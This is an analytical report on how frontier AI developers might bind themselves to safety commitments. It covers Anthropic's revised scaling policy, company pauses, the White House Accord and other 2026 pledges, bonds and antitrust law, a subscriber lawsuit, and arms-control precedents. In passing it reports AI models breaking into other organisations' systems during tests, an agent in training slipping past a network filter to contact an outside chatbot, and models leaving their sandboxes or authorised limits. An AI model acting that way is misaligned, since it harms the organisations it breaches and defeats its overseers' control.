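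Anthropic also said it had struggled to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. No company could yet meet the highest security standard Anthropic might need, which would have to withstand the most capable state hackers.

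Anthropic's old pledge may even have made the company less honest about risk. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if declaring it would require a pause.

### What the critics say

Critics objected both to the new policy and to how Anthropic had presented the old one. The old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

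Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but conceded that people could easily have thought it had bound itself. A critic who replied on the forum LessWrong wrote that in almost every conversation he had had on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

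Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a published report of high risk will not alarm the public and governments the way a pause would have. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also say Anthropic will largely be assessing itself, since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

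Even so, they ended up more positive than they began. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on overall risk, including the risk from some models it uses only internally. They also think it is better for the company to openly drop a promise than to leave in place one it wouldn't follow.

I would distinguish between breaking a promise and withdrawing it.

 

Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge, and explained why, before having to keep it. Better verification would have helped rivals detect a secret breach, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing openly.

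### Which of the two games does this resemble?

Anthropic's written commitments are consistent with an assurance problem. The company promises to delay if every relevant competitor is careful, which is when a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would gain most by racing. It makes no such promise if a close competitor is careless, and neither would a distrustful player in an assurance problem.

The policy doesn't prove that Anthropic has those preferences. A company that always intended to race could have written the same appendix, since it can expect that some competitor will always look careless or be impossible to assess. Anthropic's preferences would be tested only if it had strong evidence that all its competitors were being careful and the policy then required it to delay.

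Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which case applies. Trustworthy reports from evaluators at every frontier developer could supply that information, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would then take effect without a governing body. The promise would still cover only precautions, so it wouldn't limit how fast Anthropic develops AI once it has matched its competitors' precautions.

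Anthropic would prefer outside governance to such promises. In the same policy, it says that third parties should ideally govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Until then, it suggests that independent bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

### Pauses that nobody had agreed on

Companies also paused some work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. On 18 August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its models had broken into other organisations'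 systems during tests.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, and would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

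Rivals had few ways to check most of this. They could see that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't been released, but not whether a training run had stopped. Neither company had embedded evaluators yet, so outsiders depended mainly on what the companies and their employees told them.

If the companies' accounts are accurate, developers sometimes show restraint without an agreement. An agent that escapes and attacks other companies can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so its developer has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a leader will slow down alone when the danger is high enough.

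The August pauses were short and limited to particular kinds of work, so they are weak evidence that a company would slow down for a year on its own. A company that stops for two weeks to repair a safeguard gives up little progress. Pacing would mean giving up much more, even when the company believed its safeguards were working.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord followed admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

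1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
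4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no general provision for outsiders to check whether companies kept them. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and one company's audit can be much easier to pass than another's.

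The auditor also reports to the company's own board, which may help the company find its mistakes but doesn't show its rivals whether it has kept its commitments. None of the four layers limits computing power, capabilities or the speed of development, so every developer could comply fully and still race the others.

The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Whether a court could hold a company liable for breaking a public pledge is a separate question.

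On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories and set the first dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The last column shows what an outsider could confirm.

| Step | Date | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
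| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Whatever the company publishes |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | That the committee met, if the company says so |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because a company that has no auditor in January has plainly missed a deadline. But meeting the dates mostly shows that a company has set up the right procedures, and it could meet all four with a lenient auditor and low standards. The last date is only a target, since the companies said they "will aim" to have the committee meet by then.

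### Paris and Dumfries House

Two later pledges brought in governments and companies outside the United States. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers, and shut down their systems when things go wrong. The shutdown promise could matter a great deal, but only if the signatories agree on what counts as dangerous and someone can tell when a system becomes so. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

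The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The full list of companies in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer either.

On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a meeting he held with AI leaders in Scotland in September, followed by confidential talks organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The ten principles include keeping humans in control, sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly, and treating prudence at the frontier as common sense (Khaleej Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). They are much too general for anyone to verify. That isn't quite a failure, because their drafters wanted to set out human values and limits rather than prescribe a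 regulatory system (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).

The next table shows which large companies took part in each of the three. For the Dumfries House Principles, it lists the companies that The National named as attending the launch, not the signatories.

| Company | White House Accord | Paris call | Dumfries House launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Attended |
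| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Attended |
| Google | Signed | Didn't sign | Attended, through Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Signed | Didn't sign | Not named |
| xAI | Signed | Didn't sign | Not named |
| Nvidia | Signed | Didn't sign | Attended |
| Microsoft | Didn't sign | Signed | Attended |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting where the others signed the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Of the companies in the table, only OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all three. The accord is the only one of the three that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed. It asks them to check their own safety controls and leaves them free to develop AI as fast as they like.

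## Can competing companies bind themselves without a regulator?

A company that ignored the White House Accord would risk little more than embarrassment. Developers could make stronger promises to one another by staking money on them or writing them into an enforceable contract, and neither step requires a regulator. But a penalty deters cheating only if it exceeds what a company could gain by getting ahead, and an agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal.

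### Ways to make a broken promise expensive

Developers could use several legal and financial devices, separately or together.

| Device | Who can act on a breach | What they can get | Could it outweigh winning a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with agreed damages | Any developer that signed | A court order to pay the agreed sum or stop the forbidden work | The money probably couldn't, but an order to stop might prevent the win |
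| Money in escrow | The escrow agent pays out, and a developer that objects can sue | The deposit, which a court could tell the agent to release or return | Only if the deposit is enormous |
| Arbitration | Any developer that signed | An arbitrator's award, which a court can enforce | No more than the contract could, but the award comes sooner |
| Promise that needs enough signatures | Nobody at first, then any developer that signed | Whatever the contract provides | It adds no penalty of its own |
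| Liability for deceptive statements | Government agencies, misled customers and sometimes rivals | Corrections, refunds and sometimes fines | Very unlikely |

Developers would want to agree on damages in advance because a company that fell behind a rival that cheated would struggle to prove how much money it had lost. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is meant as a punishment. A court can also order a company to stop breaking the agreement. Stopping a training run could be worth more to rivals than any damages, because it might prevent the cheater from gaining a lead. But judges usually prefer to award money when that is an adequate remedy, and rivals would have to discover the run before it finished.

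In escrow, a neutral party, often a bank, holds money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Five developers could each make a deposit and instruct the bank to pay it out if an evaluator certifies that the depositor broke the agreement. The accused company would then have to sue to get its money back, instead of its rivals suing to collect. The money should probably go to safety research, because rivals who received it would profit from a false accusation.

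In arbitration, the parties choose a private judge and agree to accept the decision, as clothing brands did in the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety. The main advantage for AI developers would be speed. A developer that discounts payoffs by 10% for each month of delay, as in the earlier examples, treats a $10 billion payment due in two years like about $0.8 billion today. If an arbitrator can make it pay within two months, it treats the same payment like at least $8.1 billion today.

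Each developer would rather see another one stop first. A conditional promise solves this problem because each developer signs a contract that takes effect for all signatories at once, when, for example, four of five developers have signed. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, the chance that at least four will sign is 92 percent, but the chance that all five will is only 59 percent. Requiring all five lets any one of them block the agreement, while requiring only four may leave out the most reckless one.

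### How large would the bond have to be?

Suppose a developer deposits a bond B, which it loses if its rivals catch it cheating. Let G be the gain from cheating, which it keeps either way, and let q be the probability that its rivals detect the breach and prove it. Cheating then costs qB on average, so the bond deters a company that cares about average profit only if:

**q × B > G**

The table shows the bond needed to deter an ordinary breach and a breach that wins the race, using invented gains of $2 billion and $500 billion respectively.

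| Probability of detection and proof | Bond must exceed, if the gain is $2 billion | Bond must exceed, if the gain is $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $556 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $1 trillion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $2.5 trillion |

An evaluator has to both detect a breach and convince an arbitrator that it happened. If the evaluator has a 50 percent chance of noticing the $2 billion breach and then a 60 percent chance of convincing an arbitrator, q, the chance of both, is 30 percent and the bond has to exceed $6.7 billion.

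Honest companies pay for the bond too. If a developer could earn five percentage points more by investing $10 billion elsewhere, leaving it in escrow costs $500 million a year. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing it over a false alarm adds $200 million. Better detection would make the bond cheaper. At a 50 percent chance of detection, a $4 billion bond would be enough, and it would cost $280 million a year on the same assumptions.

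The rule against punitive damages makes this harder. Suppose a breach would cost the other developers $3 billion. A court might enforce a $3 billion payment, but if there is only a 20 percent chance of catching the cheat, the payment has to exceed $10 billion to deter anyone. A judge could see the other $7 billion as a punishment and refuse to enforce it. Developers could choose English law for their contract, since English courts now ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. This test is more flexible, but nobody knows how a judge would apply it to a race to develop AI.

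No bond would deter a developer that expected to dominate the world economy. A company can't lose more than it owns, and a developer with that expectation might not mind losing most of what it owns now.

Bonds would work better on promises that are easy to check. A developer could forfeit its deposit for locking out its evaluator or refusing to hand over chip records. The evaluator would notice either one almost at once, so q would be close to 100 percent and the bond would need to be only slightly larger than the gain from breaking the promise. The developer might still cheat in ways that the records don't reveal, but avoiding an inspection that it expected to fail would cost it the deposit.

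### Can anyone sue over a broken public promise?

A developer may be liable for a misleading public promise even if it has no contract with anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act when a company makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states let customers and the state attorney general sue over similar deception. A rival that loses business because of a false claim can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising.

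A company that says it is limiting its training runs while secretly exceeding the limit is making a false statement about what it is doing now. It is much harder to sue a company that meant its promise, changed its mind and announced the change, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The false claim also has to matter to customers, and most people who pay for a chatbot have probably never heard of a limit on computing power.

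The FTC often responds to deception first with an order or settlement that forbids the company to repeat it, and the largest penalties tend to follow when a company violates those terms. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order about privacy. A penalty of that size would deter a breach worth $2 billion to a company if the company thought it had more than a 40 percent chance of paying, but it would be trivial compared with the value of winning a race. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less, because it is hard to show that they deceived anyone if they said only that they "aim" to do something.

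### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. A developer that broke a pact to slow down could therefore argue that the pact violated antitrust law, and it might get its bond back. Escrow or arbitration wouldn't prevent this, because the loser could raise the same argument in court.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements among competitors as illegal per se, whatever the agreement achieved. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, or restrict output with no other purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A judge could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction of output, because customers would wait longer for better models.

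Safety is a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the rule of reason doesn't let competitors defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who say that competition is making them reckless would be making a very similar argument, and they might lose even if they persuaded a judge that a slowdown would save lives.

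The penalties could exceed any bond. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each lost $5 worth of service a month for a year, their losses would total $600 million, and the developers could owe $1.8 billion. Proving such a loss would be difficult because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

### Sharing a warning is different from sharing a timetable

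Companies have much more freedom to tell one another about dangers. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes commentary from law firms, the statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not companies' prices, output or strategic plans.

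By analogy, AI developers could probably warn one another that a model had escaped its sandbox, describe the flaw it used and share a fix. Discussing release dates for their next models, planned spending on training or how fast their models will improve would be legally riskier. Developers compete on these things, so the 2014 statement doesn't settle how the law applies to them.

The wording of an agreement matters too. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A shared rule that a model must pass certain tests before release falls between the two. It sets no date, but it could delay every company that fails. Whoever designs the tests could also make them hardest for a rival.

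Embedded evaluators avoid most of this difficulty, because each developer can decide on its own to admit them. Companies could then learn what their rivals are doing from the evaluators' published reports, without exchanging anything directly. The evaluators would still need to be careful with details about unreleased models, since those could help competitors coordinate their releases.

### The lawsuit against four developers

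On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

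Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. They cite the essay and the agreement that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed the same day, and say the coordination began to take shape with the employees' July statement. They object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

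Two recent cases in other industries suggest that public statements can help to get such a lawsuit past its first stage:

- In August, a Massachusetts judge let students proceed against 32 colleges that allegedly agreed not to compete for applicants admitted early. She treated a joint statement as direct evidence of an agreement, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed*.
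- In September, an Illinois judge let buyers proceed against 12 makers of containerboard, the material in cardboard boxes. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) explains that closely timed announcements before repeated price rises helped to suggest an agreement.

The AI case looks weaker in one respect, because the companies' leaders named no speed limit, date or amount of computing power when they endorsed Amodei's proposal. By contrast, the colleges allegedly exchanged lists of admitted students, and the containerboard makers' prices rose by about 30 percent in total. The plaintiffs in the AI case have to show that the leaders agreed to do something, not merely that they shared an opinion. A written pact with a bond and a timetable would give the plaintiffs proof of an agreement.

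SpaceXAI has since tried to split off the claims against it and invoked arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That decision didn't settle whether the four companies had an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

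On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, a court order would bind the companies, and they wouldn't need a pact to stop.

### What have antitrust officials said?

Amodei expected the antitrust problem. He asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

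Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, suspected that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on 15 September. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was also considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover new threats from AI. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that week that his company had already spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

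Former officials also doubted that companies needed special treatment. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said AI is not exempt from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that antitrust law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety.

Kanter is probably right about sharing warnings. But a developer in an assurance problem needs an agreement about pace, the kind of agreement that carries the most antitrust risk.

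Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One proposal they received would set a 25 percent market-share threshold for research collaborations. That threshold would do little for a pacing agreement, which needs nearly all the leading developers to join.

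### Would an exemption help?

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether developers that agree to slow down should get special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that shut out competitors. Another thought that developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, and that the government should regulate them directly. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and some smaller technology companies.

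Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its terms. A limit on the largest training runs would give smaller companies time to catch up. But if every new developer had to pass expensive tests designed by the leaders, the agreement would help keep newcomers out. Congress or an agency could allow the limit but not the testing requirement.

The main argument for an antitrust exemption is that private parties can sue. Agencies can issue guidance on how they intend to use their own powers, and judges may find it persuasive, but it can't stop a subscriber from suing. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The table compares several kinds of permission.

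| Permission | What the government does | Could a customer still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Updated guidance | The agencies explain what they are unlikely to challenge | Yes |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge one described plan | Yes |
| Notice of a joint research venture | The agencies record the venture, and the law limits its liability | Yes, but usually for actual losses and not three times as much |
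| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The government sponsors the agreement and supervises it | Yes, but companies that follow the agreement have a defence |
| Exemption by statute | Congress makes defined conduct lawful | Only over conduct outside the exemption |

A joint research venture would suit shared work on safety tests better than it would suit a promise to do less research. The Defense Production Act might cover more, but its voluntary agreements are for threats to national defence, and it isn't clear that slowing AI development would qualify. A new statute from Congress could remove more of the doubt, but it wouldn't protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe.

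Several of the experts worried that Congress would write a bad exemption, and one said that guidance is easier to correct than a statute. A statute could reduce this risk by covering only named limits, requiring the companies to publish them, letting any developer join and expiring after a year or two. It could also keep discussions of prices and customers illegal.

Congress could instead order developers to slow down, which wouldn't require any agreement among them. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which its sponsor hoped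 to get in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Permission without a governing body

Each developer can, on its own, give evaluators access, publish its own limits, accept liability for lying about them, and warn its rivals about dangers. Developers could probably also sign contracts about evaluators' access and back them with bonds, as long as the terms don't restrict what they build or when they release it. A binding promise about the pace of development would carry a serious legal risk unless the government approved it first. Developers would also need courts, at least as a backstop, because an arbitrator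 can't seize a company's money or stop its computers.

But a government doesn't govern the companies just by allowing a pact. The companies would still write the limit, choose whether to sign and decide when to leave, and a judge would apply only the terms they wrote. The government could refuse permission if they excluded smaller rivals or kept the terms secret. It would become a governing body only if it could also change the limit against their wishes or impose it on a developer that refused to sign.

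## Which arms control agreements needed a standing organisation?

When governments limit their weapons by treaty, no court above them can seize a bond or order a factory to stop work. Enemies have still sometimes kept such agreements for years, and the institutions supporting those agreements have varied widely. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Nearly every country has joined a ban on biological weapons that has no inspectors. For nuclear material and chemical weapons, governments set up international agencies with their own inspectors.

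### Two rivals who inspected each other

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). These missiles suited a treaty well because they are large, they have no other use, and the ban was total, so owning even one was a violation.

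Inspectors first visited every site that either side had declared, 31 American and 133 Soviet, to check the numbers. Each side could then make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants around the clock. When inspections ended in May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successors had carried out 540.

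Nobody outside the two governments judged the results. In National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an American inspection official described his job as recording what he found and sending it to Washington, where others decided whether the Soviets had complied. The two sides discussed problems in a Special Verification Commission, which could act only if both agreed. It met 26 times in 13 years according to the State Department, or 23 times according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). It mainly settled how inspections would run, and the two sides amended those procedures 16 times.

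The New START treaty of 2010 had the same design. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023), and both carried out all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By mid-2022 they had also exchanged 24,296 notices about the location and condition of their forces, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

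The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but it allowed inspections only for a limited period. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, and raised the matter from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Russia denied it. The treaty's commission met again in 2016 and 2017 but had no power to decide who was right, so the United States could either tolerate the missile or leave. An impartial ruling would have made Russia's denials harder to believe, though it wouldn't have removed the missile.

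New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, according to the State Department (2023), and then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia complained about unequal access and American policy on the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty but would keep to the main limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States responded by withholding data on its missile tests. In its report for 2024, the State Department (2025) said it couldn't certify that Russia was complying. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

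Inspections were probably in Russia's own interest, as the Arms Control Association (2023) had argued, but Russia blocked them to pursue a separate dispute with the United States. AI companies also sue one another, poach one another's staff and compete for government contracts. Any of them could lock out an evaluator over a dispute unrelated to safety.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has almost 190 members. They promise not to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can call a meeting, or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. A support unit with a handful of staff organises meetings and collects reports but can't inspect anything.

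The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected that it came from a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No outsider had a right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when the head of one of the institutes, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

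The Soviet programme is a reason to worry about relying on whistleblowers. It had far more people than the AI teams described earlier, yet its leaders hid its scale for about 15 years. Engineers in California don't live in a police state, but fear of the same employer could keep many of them quiet at once.

Inspectors might not have proved much either. British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that their hosts were lying, but they had no confession or weapon to prove it. Proof is hard to find because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. Still, a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have given outsiders a chance to test the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak there, ten years before anyone defected from the weapons programme.

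Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. In 2022 Russia became the first member to make a formal complaint to the Security Council, about laboratories in Ukraine. The Council did not investigate, because only two of its members voted to do so, while three voted against and ten abstained.

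### Inspectors for countries that made different promises

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 can keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

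The agency's work resembles the accounting for chip-hours described earlier. Inspectors check a country's records against their own measurements, seals and cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency normally aims to detect such a loss within a month if the material is ready to use, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is uranium that needs more enrichment. Each deadline is based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. The agency therefore has a reasonable idea of its longest workable detection lag, which nobody can yet calculate for AI.

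Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency make around 3,000 inspections and other checks a year. If they find a problem, they report it to a board of 35 governments, which can vote to declare a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council. The accused country can't veto the board's decision, but a permanent member of the Council can veto any punishment by the Council.

Until 1991 inspectors mostly visited places that countries had declared. They found all of Iraq's declared material present at its main nuclear centre, but nobody had established whether Iraq had anything else. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors discovered how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit them almost anywhere.

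The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including research and factories that handle no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to other places on as little as 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. But the agency couldn't impose it, and countries that refused could continue under the old rules.

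Detection worked much better in North Korea but didn't prevent a bomb. In 1992 the agency's laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. After a decade of negotiations and a temporary freeze, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

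### An organisation that can outvote its members

All 193 members of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention promised to give up chemical weapons completely. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched eight countries destroy 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. In a normal year, the OPCW also makes about 240 visits to ordinary chemical plants whose products could be used to make weapons.

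Any member of the OPCW can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused member can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever used this power, so even a strong right to inspect depends on a member being willing to accuse another.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that was identifying who had carried out the attacks. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify those responsible. The staff concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

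The OPCW acted as a governing body, by the definition used here, when it took on a new power in 2018 that some members opposed. An agreement between two equals couldn't have gained a power that one of them opposed. The punishment was weak, though, because losing a vote at the OPCW does little harm to a government that gasses its own citizens.

### Openness can make an agreement too dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals don't use inspections more often to verify each other's promises because the inspectors would learn too much. Someone who searches a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

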